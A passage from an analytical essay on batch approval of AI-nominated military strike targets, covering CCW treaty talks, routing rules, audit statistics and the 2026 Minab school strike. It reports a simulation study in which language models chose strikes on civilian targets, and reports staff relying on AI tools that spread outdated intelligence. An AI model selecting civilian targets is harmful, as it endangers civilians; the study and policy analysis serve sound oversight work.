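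The real disagreement is about whether a machine's assessment could ever be legally sufficient in such a place. Sari thinks it could if the system performed well enough, and he expects more tasks to pass from people to machines over time. The ICRC rules it out however good the system becomes. With today's technology, they would reach similar conclusions about a routing rule. Both could allow machine selection among isolated radars, and neither would let software approve the strike on the office block.

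### Consideration for the person killed

The moral argument goes further than the law. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that nobody may give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a person has determined, in each case, that the force is morally and legally legitimate. Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a human being must make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost. He thought that letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if it saved lives on average. A 2018 ICRC paper argues that how a person comes to be killed, including the process behind the decision, matters to human dignity.

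All three addressed autonomous weapons, but the argument also applies to batch approval. A commander who approves 800 software-selected targets in one batch has not considered any of the people there.

One reply is that individual review often doesn't provide consideration either. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that speed, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. Small Wars Journal proposes that a reviewer should be able to explain why the software recommended a target and what the software can't do, such as tell a man with a weapon from a man with a shovel. Twenty seconds is hardly enough for that. If the moral argument is sound, both rushed individual review and batch approval are wrong.

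Another reply is that soldiers have long killed people they never saw. Gunners fire at map coordinates, and a Harpy may kill a radar's crew. Even a careful reviewer of a radar site checks whether the radar is military without knowing who is on shift. The law generally permits attacks on enemy soldiers because they are soldiers, without requiring anyone to assess them individually. A duty to consider every person killed would rule out most modern warfare.

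Asaro's side can still make a more modest claim, that someone must at least decide that each strike is worth the deaths it will cause. The gunners' commander made that decision about the position they shelled, but a commander who approved an open class of targets did not make it for each strike. The comparison with artillery doesn't refute this claim, which is most persuasive when software nominates a particular person because of his movements or contacts.

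Requiring a person to judge every target can lead to more deaths. In the earlier invented example, a brief look at every nomination left 19 more wrong targets than the hybrid scheme did. Insisting on the requirement in that case would be hard to justify as respect for the people those strikes would kill. This conflict disappears if there are enough reviewers to examine every nomination carefully.

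### The Geneva text of 2026

Governments have spent years discussing how much human judgment autonomous weapons require. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked from a draft called the rolling text. One version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, includes a provision on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons.

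The June 2026 version kept the requirement and added that a responsible chain of command must ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this wording could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must carry it out. Sari favours the first reading and the ICRC the second, so the draft left their dispute unresolved.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. It requires "control and human judgment", a phrase in which "human" no longer directly modifies "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for "human" to apply to both terms. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the older wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that the references to human judgment create no new legal standard and do not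 require constant, direct human control.

The report's definition covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal effect, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before adoption that this means a group that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. The exclusion does not apply if people only define a class and the system determines which objects in it to attack. This is much the same distinction as the one between approving a batch as a closed list and approving it as an open class.

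### The November conference and systems that only recommend

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the September report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The existing treaty's Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, did not start those negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But decisions require consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". At about 3:30 a.m. on the last day, "elaborate" replaced it.

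The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but they did not settle its legal status or mention prohibitions or restrictions. Because the instrument requires consensus, any party, including Russia or the United States, can block binding rules later. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

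Neither the September report nor the November decision sets rules for software that only recommends targets. If a person orders each strike, even after only a glance or as part of a batch, the arrangement seems to fall outside the definition. Shoker and Dorsey object that the focus on fully autonomous weapons diverts attention from the recommendation tools that militaries already use. The ordinary law of war, including Article 57, still governs the use of those tools because it applies to every attack, however the attacker found the target.

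The definition might reach some of them indirectly. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final text covers components "operating together" with one. The chair said the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), because in a military network the sensor that finds a target and the program that validates it may change from one strike to the next. Read literally, the new wording could make such a program part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed information to one. The program might then need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, although it is unclear whether the governments intended that.

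## The case that the routing rule is itself a targeting decision

In the invented list of ten nominations, the fuel trucks moved into the batch only because someone lowered the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.85. No reviewer would then see them before the strike. According to a third view of batch approval, whoever lowers the threshold makes a targeting decision, and the military should review it as one. People who hold this view can still accept batch approval if someone with the right authority has examined the routing rule.

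### The argument and who makes it

The argument has five steps:

1. The routing rule determines which nominations no person will examine individually.
2. Each input to the rule carries a judgment about acceptable harm. A radius of 200 metres treats a family 210 metres away as safe enough, and a confidence threshold implies how many reviews are worth doing to avoid one wrong strike.
3. Whoever sets the inputs therefore decides how much risk civilians will bear across a whole class of strikes.
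4. That person may be an engineer, a contractor or a distant staff officer, while the commander who signs the batch answers for the strikes.
5. A military should therefore review the rule as carefully as it would review a decision to attack.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. A sceptic could object to the third that almost everything before a strike affects who dies, including buying satellites and hiring analysts, and nobody calls those targeting decisions. The view therefore needs a dividing line, and a workable one is whether changing a setting would move identifiable nominations into or out of human review. The confidence threshold meets that test because changing it moved the fuel trucks. Buying a satellite doesn't meet it, since the purchase changes what analysts know about a target but not who has to examine it.

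Klonowska (2026), in *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, comes closest to making the argument, although her subject is military decision-support software in general. She interviewed military practitioners in the United States and the Netherlands, and concludes that developers build subjective choices into such software when they select data and design models, and that this shifts authority towards the developers.

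She found that militaries struggle to interpret confidence scores and that users often get frustrated. Some militaries have therefore experimented with setting thresholds in advance, so that users are less likely to reject the system. A routing rule that uses a threshold chosen for that reason reflects what users will put up with, which may have little to do with how many wrong strikes a commander would accept.

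The fourth step holds only in some militaries. A commander who wrote the rule himself answers for both the rule and the strikes, but responsibility is harder to place if a contractor set the threshold. Klonowska pointed out in an interview published by the University of Amsterdam (2026) that the law of war applies to states and does not directly require companies to follow its principles. A court could still try an engineer for a war crime, but someone who lowered a threshold to shorten a queue is unlikely to have had the necessary intent.

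Article 57 of Additional Protocol I might apply to some people who write routing rules, because it requires precautions from those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. An officer who writes the rule for tomorrow's 400 strikes seems to fit that description. A programmer who chose a default setting for all customers two years ago probably doesn't, because he had no particular attack in mind. The duty would then fall on the commander who uses the default, and he can't carry it out without knowing that the setting exists. Klonowska similarly expects commanders to question whether relying on the software is reasonable in their situation.

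Jessica Dorsey (2025), a legal scholar at Utrecht, traces the military habit of quantifying targeting decisions from the Vietnam War to AI. She raises a related worry, that computed values may displace judgment about the particular case. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues more hopefully that AI is likely to make some vague elements of targeting law more objective.

A routing rule can be objective in the sense that software applies a 200-metre radius consistently, but choosing 200 metres over 400 is still a value judgment. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes a tendency in abstract discussions to treat the certainty an attacker needs as a single threshold. A routing rule with one confidence number puts that simplification into practice.

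### Small expected harms that add up

Suppose a commander approves 400 strikes, each with 0.9 expected civilian deaths, under a casualty cutoff of 1. Collateral damage estimation rounds 0.9 up to 1, which does not exceed the cutoff, so none of the strikes goes to a higher commander. The expected total is 360 civilian deaths, whereas a single strike with two expected deaths would have needed higher approval.

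A commander who approves one such strike can reasonably hope that nobody will die. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, a common model for rare events, the chance of no deaths is about 41 percent. Over 400 independent strikes, that chance is practically zero, and the total number of deaths will nearly always fall between 320 and 400.

Errors that all the estimates share make the total less predictable. If the true population density is 50 percent higher than the figure in the tables, each strike has 1.35 expected deaths. That rounds up to 2, so all 400 strikes should have gone to a higher commander, and the expected total is 540 deaths.

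The law judges proportionality one attack at a time, so 400 lawful strikes remain lawful whatever their total expected civilian harm. But a senior commander or political leader would expect to decide whether to accept that total, and the routing rule doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

A stricter trigger that escalates any strike with a civilian nearby would send all 400 to individual review. But harm can still accumulate through misidentification. In the earlier example, 16 of the 800 batch targets were misidentified. If each of those strikes killed five civilians, 80 would die, even though every casualty estimate in the batch was zero.

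### Four ways to hide the decision

Classifying the rule hides it from the public, though there is a sound reason for some secrecy. An enemy who knew that every target within 300 metres of a hospital went to a reviewer could park a launcher near one to gain time. Commanders and military lawyers can still read a classified rule, so secrecy doesn't prevent review inside the military.

The public has to rely on people with security clearances, such as inspectors general, to check the routing rule. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security staff who said the Trump administration had fired inspectors general, lowered the level at which officials can authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

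Software settings can hide the rule from the commander. If he sees only that a target has passed Palantir's check for nearby civilian sites, he may never learn which radius his staff chose.

Klonowska found something similar in the displays of Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that experiments with drones and AI in the Middle East. Such a display is supposed to bring all the data together in a "single pane of glass", but it relies on systems from many private companies. She concludes that these displays influence what users consider worth their attention before they make any decision.

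Dividing the work among several offices can leave nobody in charge of the result. Weapons experts calculate the radii, regional commands fill in the population tables, intelligence staff maintain the no-strike list and a company trains the recognition model. Suppose the correct estimate for a strike is 1.5 expected deaths and the cutoff for individual review is 1. If one office underestimates the affected area by 20 percent and another underestimates the population density by 20 percent, the estimate falls to 0.96 and the strike stays in the batch without anyone having decided that it should.

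If the rule changes without notice, even people who have already reviewed it do not know its current form. A legal adviser who approved the settings in March may not know that an engineer changed them in June.

Publishing the rule would solve only the problem of classification. The commander would also need to see and sign every setting so that none stayed hidden. Catching errors that build up between offices would require testing the whole rule, and catching unannounced changes would require a log.

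### What rules of engagement already do

A military lawyer could reply that none of this is new, because rules of engagement already sort strikes by target type and expected harm, and a senior officer signs those rules and is accountable for them. Every large organisation relies on general rules, and nobody could fight a war by making every decision from scratch.

The reply is strong, but those who make it concede the main point. Militaries already treat rules of engagement as serious command decisions, and proponents of the third view want them to treat a routing rule the same way. If a senior commander has signed an order that states the radii, the threshold, the target classes and the age of the data, and lawyers have reviewed it, critics can no longer object that the decision was hidden, only that it was bad.

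Even if someone signs the routing rule, nobody separately approves the strikes in the batch tier, whereas Central Command's 2009 rules still required some commander to approve each strike.

People who apply a written order can also notice a case its author did not foresee, such as a launcher parked beside a wedding. Software that checks distance and confidence will miss the wedding unless someone has included it in the data.

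### When the threshold depends on a model

The effect of a confidence threshold can change even if the number stays the same. Suppose engineers retrain the model behind the earlier batch of 800, which contained 16 wrong targets, and its scores rise slightly. Another 100 nominations now score above 0.90, and 20 of those are wrong. The commander's order still specifies 0.90, but the batch now contains 36 wrong targets, more than twice as many as before. Reviewers might mistake the change for an improvement because their queue would shrink from 200 nominations to 100.

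An order to keep civilians 200 metres away doesn't have this problem, because the length of a metre is fixed. It can still go wrong if the population data are poor.

Retraining is routine. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that the interface, data and models of these systems change constantly, with engineers working alongside commanders. She said that small changes to code can have big consequences and that militaries usually cannot test the updated systems adequately. She calls this process "tinkering" and considers it necessary and problematic.

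Treating each software update as a possible change to the routing rule is better than freezing the software. Retraining restored Project Maven's scores in Ukrainian snow, so a military that banned updates could have kept a worse system. Before a new model goes into use, staff could run last week's nominations through both versions and list every target that moves into the batch. In the example, the list would have included the additional 100 nominations, and reviewers could have checked them.

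### Language models with different tolerances for harm

A language model can have a tolerance for civilian harm that nobody wrote down as a threshold. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared three models in 90 simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. The scenario was the same each time except for its setting, which was one of three regions.

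| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a casualty figure averaged from three historical attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge on a supply route to 221 for a residential city. The average per strike was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across the models, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. If real planning tools behaved this way, a test on the first day of a campaign could understate the harm from the strikes they would select in the second week.

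The differences between models are less certain than they appear from the averages. LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 to strike a civilian target at least once, but the data showed no significant difference between those two. The three models hardly differed on dual-use targets. The region had little effect on how often the models struck civilian targets.

The simulations are also very different from the work of a targeting cell. Their menu of targets included a refugee camp and a religious gathering, which no lawful target list would include. Each simulation involved 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets less than 1.5 percent of the time. Drinkall intends the casualty figures for comparing models, not for predicting deaths, and all three models are now out of date.

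Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 supports this. An officer who replaced one with the other could change the expected harm without editing any written rule, and a procurement office might treat the change as an ordinary software purchase.

### Two civilian precedents

Civilian authorities have faced the same question about scores and sorting tools. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a loan refusal. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

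The court was worried about a gap in protection. The lender often can't explain how the agency calculated the score, and the agency would owe the applicant no explanation if the score didn't count as a decision. The ruling has no legal force in targeting, but its reasoning fits the batch tier well, because a commander who doesn't examine a nomination because its score is 0.93 draws on that score about as strongly as anyone could.

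From 2015, the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. Officials still decided every case, but they examined the red ones more closely. Campaigners argued in court that the tool was discriminatory and that past refusals influenced later ratings, making the tool reinforce its own results. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020 without accepting the allegations. No judge had ruled by then, so the case set no legal precedent.

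It does illustrate how a sorting tool can appear to confirm its own rule. Officials who look harder at red applications will probably find more reasons to refuse them. Batch approval could have the opposite effect, because a class of targets that nobody reviews has few recorded mistakes and so continues to look low-risk.

### Who reviews the American method

The United States already has offices that maintain the collateral damage part of a routing rule. In a 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff divided this work among the Joint Staff's targeting office, the Joint Targeting School, the regional commands, the armed services, several support agencies and the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness. The last group produces the data and software that planners use to match weapons to targets, and works on the accuracy of casualty and damage estimates. The instruction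 predates Project Maven, so it did not assign anyone to review a recognition model's confidence threshold.

The group's tools and data supported more than 500 strike packages in fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*. Some of the most visible strikes that year, in three named operations, used about 3,600 weapons. An error in the group's tables could therefore affect hundreds of approvals at once.

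The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, and that it does not need statistics on how well the software aids perform in operations. These positions are hard to reconcile, because updating a table after studying explosions can improve the estimated radius, but only comparing predicted with actual casualties can show whether the final estimates are right. DOT&E reports that the group automatically collected more than 90,000 strike products in fiscal 2023, so the data for this comparison may now exist.

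DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has since lost about half its staff. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it in May 2025 to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Former officials told the site that the office's second opinions might suffer, though safety might not.

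The GAO, the congressional watchdog, has since found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office also shortened its oversight list in 2025, which the GAO attributed to several causes. These findings concern weapons testing in general. They mean that fewer people are available to test software such as Maven independently, but they do not show that the munitions group's tables have become less accurate.

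Central Command had promised to keep its civilian protection team, but the team had shrunk from ten people to one by July 2026, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Losing records makes it especially hard to review a routing rule, because staff need past cases to find out which kinds of "low-risk" strike went wrong.

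Some of this may be reversible. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and that the reaction to hundreds of civilian deaths since the cuts may lead to its partial restoration.

### What a review of the rule would involve

A serious review would start with one named officer, senior enough to answer for the total expected harm, signing the complete rule. A single sheet would list the target classes, radii, thresholds, data sources and software version. The signature would mean little unless the officer also saw recent error rates at the chosen threshold. Otherwise he could approve a threshold of 0.90 for a model as overconfident as the one the Air Force tested.

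Lawyers would then review the rule for the place where commanders will use it. Klonowska notes that no binding treaty explicitly governs decision-support software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires legal review of new weapons and of any new "means or method of warfare". A program that sorts nominations is not obviously a weapon, but a new way of choosing targets could count as a method.

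A military could avoid that dispute by reviewing the rule anyway. One review at the time of purchase would not be enough, since a rule that is acceptable for radars in a desert may be unlawful in a city.

A log would record each change to the settings, data or model, along with who made it and why. The approval would also expire, perhaps after 72 hours in a fast campaign, and immediately if the software changed. Renewal could become a formality, but it would at least require somebody to look at the log.

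A cap on total expected harm would address the problem of the 400 strikes. With a cap of 20 expected civilian deaths, the batch would pause after 22 strikes at 0.9 each, and a more senior commander would decide whether to continue. The total should also include deaths from misidentification. If 2 percent of the targets are misidentified and each of those strikes kills five civilians, that adds 0.1 expected deaths per strike, and the batch pauses after 20. Commanders may come to treat the cap as an allowance to use up. The casualty cutoff carried the same danger, which is a reason to require justification for each strike as well as for the total.

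A nomination with missing data should go to a reviewer, but a database can easily record "no information about civilians" and "no civilians" as the same zero. Old data should also count as missing. In the invented case of the storehouse that became a school, every field had an entry, so a check for blanks would have found nothing. A rule that escalated any building whose use nobody had confirmed in the past year would have caught it, but would also have made the queue longer.

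### What random audits can establish

All these safeguards depend on knowing how often the batch tier is wrong. To estimate this with a random audit, staff pick nominations from the batch by lottery and examine them as thoroughly as they would an escalated case. Checking nominations that look suspicious would also be useful, but it would not give an error rate for the whole batch.

Suppose auditors check 300 nominations from a batch of 10,000 and find no errors. If 1 percent of the batch were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about 5 percent. The auditors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent, which still allows up to 100 wrong targets in the batch. At 50 minutes per nomination, the audit takes 250 hours, compared with 1,667 hours to give all 10,000 a ten-minute look.

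The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch only 70 percent, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 1.4 percent, or 140 wrong targets. The result is also weaker for subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 nominations are in towns, where mistakes are likely to kill the most people, the error rate there could still be almost 10 percent even if auditors find no errors. Auditors could reduce this uncertainty by checking more urban targets.

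Audits are better at detecting a sudden failure than at proving that a system is safe. In the earlier case, the error rate in the batch rose from 2 to 10 percent without reviewers noticing. Suppose auditors who recognise every error check 30 nominations a day and suspend batch approval if they find three or more errors. They would raise a false alarm on about 2 percent of normal days and detect the failure on its first day about 59 percent of the time. The audit would take 25 person-hours a day and would protect people in the current batch only if it finished before the strikes began.

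## Are the targets rated low-risk really low-risk?

The invented storehouse stayed in the batch tier because the files did not show that it had become a school. Something very similar happened in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether a commander approved the Minab target individually or as one entry on a list, but the case is the best recent test of whether the data behind a low-risk rating can be trusted.

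### How a school got onto a target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school shared a block with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. Airwars (2026), from a group that records civilian casualties, cites satellite images showing that the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016. Common Dreams, summarising a CNN report, says the school had a fence and a separate entrance by 2016. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. By 2018 the school had brightly coloured walls. Within two weeks of the strike, Reuters found the school's website, which had dozens of photographs of its pupils.

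At least one American analyst noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, reports that the analyst recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff type its entries by hand. Harici reports that the move to a newer system, MARS, was years behind schedule and that both systems showed that the information needed updating before use.

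The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall, the play area and the bright paint were all in place by then, so someone who looked closely at even the old image might have recognized the school. The description of the building as naval property was even older and had been wrong for about ten years.

A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* explained how an entry can stay listed that long: specialists designate a building as a possible target years ahead, with layers of oversight, but then nobody may look at it again until someone considers a strike. People familiar with the Minab strike told the Washington Post that the school was on an American target list (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*,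 2026). *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reports that Central Command then produced the coordinates from the outdated information. In a letter of 24 July, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school was on preselected lists of "verified targets".

### The strike and the death toll

The war began on a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian working week. Iranian authorities reported explosions in the area from about 10:45 a.m., and the school started calling parents to collect their children. One family got its call at 11:08. The first missile hit at about 11:20, and one teacher said a second followed in less than a minute. At least six other strikes hit the naval compound. Munitions experts identified fragments from the school as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Of the countries fighting, only the United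 States is known to have Tomahawks.

Death tolls range from 156 to 182:

| Source | Killed |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus |
| Airwars, October 2026 | 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children |
| NPR, in WYSU (2026) | At least 165 |
| The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

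The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. The prosecutor lowered an earlier count of 168 after a detailed investigation, and Airwars matched names against independent sources. Rescuers could not identify about 40 percent of the bodies in the first days, so double counting is likely.

The timing mattered too. An analyst who knew of a school next to a base could have restricted the strike to the night, but planners who thought the building belonged to the navy had no such reason to wait.

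The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Donald Trump first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American strike and described the school's location as an active Revolutionary Guard base. But the school was walled off from the neighbouring base and was not part of it, even if the base was active.

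### The warnings that commanders set aside

In July, CNN reported, citing three unnamed sources, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again. Two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the Minab school strike.

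Analysts normally assess a strike in three stages, and the third is a full review of the satellite images and other intelligence. On 16 July, CNN's Cohen also reported, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that analysts had finished the first two stages within a week but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. An American official replied that a separate Pentagon inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the inquiry needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

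That is a reasonable explanation for a delay, but American forces were still bombing Iran in July. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders could have used them to avoid further mistakes. The investigating officer reportedly submitted a report in April. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) asked in a letter for the complete report and an unclassified version by 20 July.

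*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises an account of the unreleased inquiry that Bloomberg obtained in September. According to officials involved, the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than the findings, since AI was one of four causes.

### Whether AI was to blame

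The most specific claim against AI is that some Central Command staff thought the Maven Smart System would flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about a target. The claim appears in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an account of the September findings from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). A Palantir spokesperson answered that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, these staff believed the software was doing a check that its maker considered the military's job.

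In March, however, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on a human mistake of a kind common in war. The newspaper also reported that Claude, the language model that then worked with Maven, helped intelligence officers identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

The officials' point about the origin of the mistake is convincing, since people classified the building as naval property long before Maven existed, and people failed to correct it. But software can spread an old mistake quickly. The Arms Control Association describes how commanders could use Maven and Claude to produce target lists by category, ranked by strategic importance, in minutes. If an officer asked for naval facilities near the Strait of Hormuz, a school mislabeled as one would appear among the real ones. It is still unknown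 whether anything like this happened with the Minab entry.

The two accounts are also hard to reconcile. CNN reported that the databases displayed warnings and senior commanders bypassed them, while Bloomberg reported that staff relied on a different program to provide warnings. Both could be true if the warnings in the databases never reached the people who worked in Maven. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* asks the inquiry to examine how AI may have been used in gathering intelligence, choosing targets and taking precautions. That would show whether the warnings failed to pass from one system to another or whether somebody read them and went ahead anyway.

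### Where a routing rule could have stopped the strike

Here is how the invented routing rule's three triggers, plus a fourth for old information, would probably have treated the school.

| Trigger | What the files probably contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A building that matched its own entry | No escalation |
| Protected site nearby | No entry for the school, and perhaps none for the clinic beside it | Escalation only if the clinic or another site was listed |
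| Civilians nearby | Population figures for the surrounding streets | Possible escalation |
| Old information | A notice that the entry needed updating | Escalation |

As with the storehouse, the confidence trigger would have failed at any threshold. The civilian trigger might, by luck, have sent the target to individual review if the data showed families in neighbouring houses. The reviewer would then have considered those houses, perhaps chosen a smaller warhead, and approved the strike on the school using the same description, which was ten years old.

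Only the fourth trigger addresses the actual mistake, and the database warnings already served a similar purpose. If analysts also used the seven-year-old images for the collateral damage estimate, the images were about 28 times as old as the normal 90-day limit allows.

The command may have had time to check the expired entries, even if commanders bypassed the warnings because there were too many of them. If 400 of the first day's 1,000 targets had expired entries, checking each against a recent image for ten minutes would take 67 hours, or one eight-hour shift for nine analysts. Much of the target list predated the war, so the command had more than a day to do this. Some entries would have needed far more than ten minutes, but probably not the entry for a building with a playground, painted walls and a website.

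Minab therefore supports parts of all three views of batch approval. It is strong evidence that the routing rule should be treated as a targeting decision, because whoever decided to ignore the expiry notices changed the level of risk for every target that had one. It also supports having a person judge each target, provided that the person has new evidence. Earlier reviewers did not correct the building's entry, so another look at the same file might have achieved nothing. Supporters of sorting can point out that this entry would probably have gone to a reviewer under a rule that automatically escalated old entries and that commanders could not waive.

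### What lawyers make of it

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and that this was no "blameless mistake". The argument is persuasive because the building could not move, planners had months or years to check it, and journalists established its use within days from commercial images and the internet.

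It is harder to show that anyone committed a war crime, because that depends on what particular people knew and intended. In March, Amnesty International (2026) argued that if the attackers failed to take the necessary precautions, they recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack, which authorities must investigate as a war crime. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission noted that the United States had not answered its requests for information.

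Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning, though its writer has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran have all committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

One difficulty is the word "indiscriminate", which normally describes attacks not aimed at a specific military objective. Here the attackers apparently aimed at one specific building, believing it was military. The mission's conclusion is easier to defend if commanders knew that the information might be wrong and chose not to check, so CNN's account of the bypassed warnings matters a great deal, as does their exact wording. A commander would learn much less from a general notice that an entry has expired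 than from a note that the building may now be a school.

A state can also break the law of war without any individual having committed a crime. The law professors Amann and Dannenbaum treat these questions separately. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) examines whether the strike violated the law, and their second article, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, deals with American accountability. The first question is more useful to someone designing a routing rule, because a rule that lets expired entries through may put the state in breach even if every officer acted in good faith.

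### What Central Command changed afterwards

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help prevent failures like the one at Minab. Software can compare every entry in the target database with other databases, recent images and public web pages far faster than analysts can, and it might have matched the 2019 note with the naval label.

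People may again assume the software has done the checking. Suppose 100 entries in a database are wrong and analysts working alone find 50 of them. The command then adds a program that finds 40 percent of the errors. If the analysts work as hard as before and the two checks fail independently, only 30 errors remain. If the analysts stop looking because they trust the program, 60 remain, which is more than the 50 they missed when working alone.

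Everyone should therefore still carry out the existing checks when the new ones are added. A member of the military would also have to be responsible for the result, given Palantir's view that identifying gaps in the intelligence is not its job. An alert is useful only if a commander can't dismiss it for expediency.

### Hawija: a danger outside the estimate

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija where the Islamic State group was making car bombs. The planners had identified the target correctly. They chose to strike at night, when they expected the industrial district to be empty, and the estimate was that no civilians would die.

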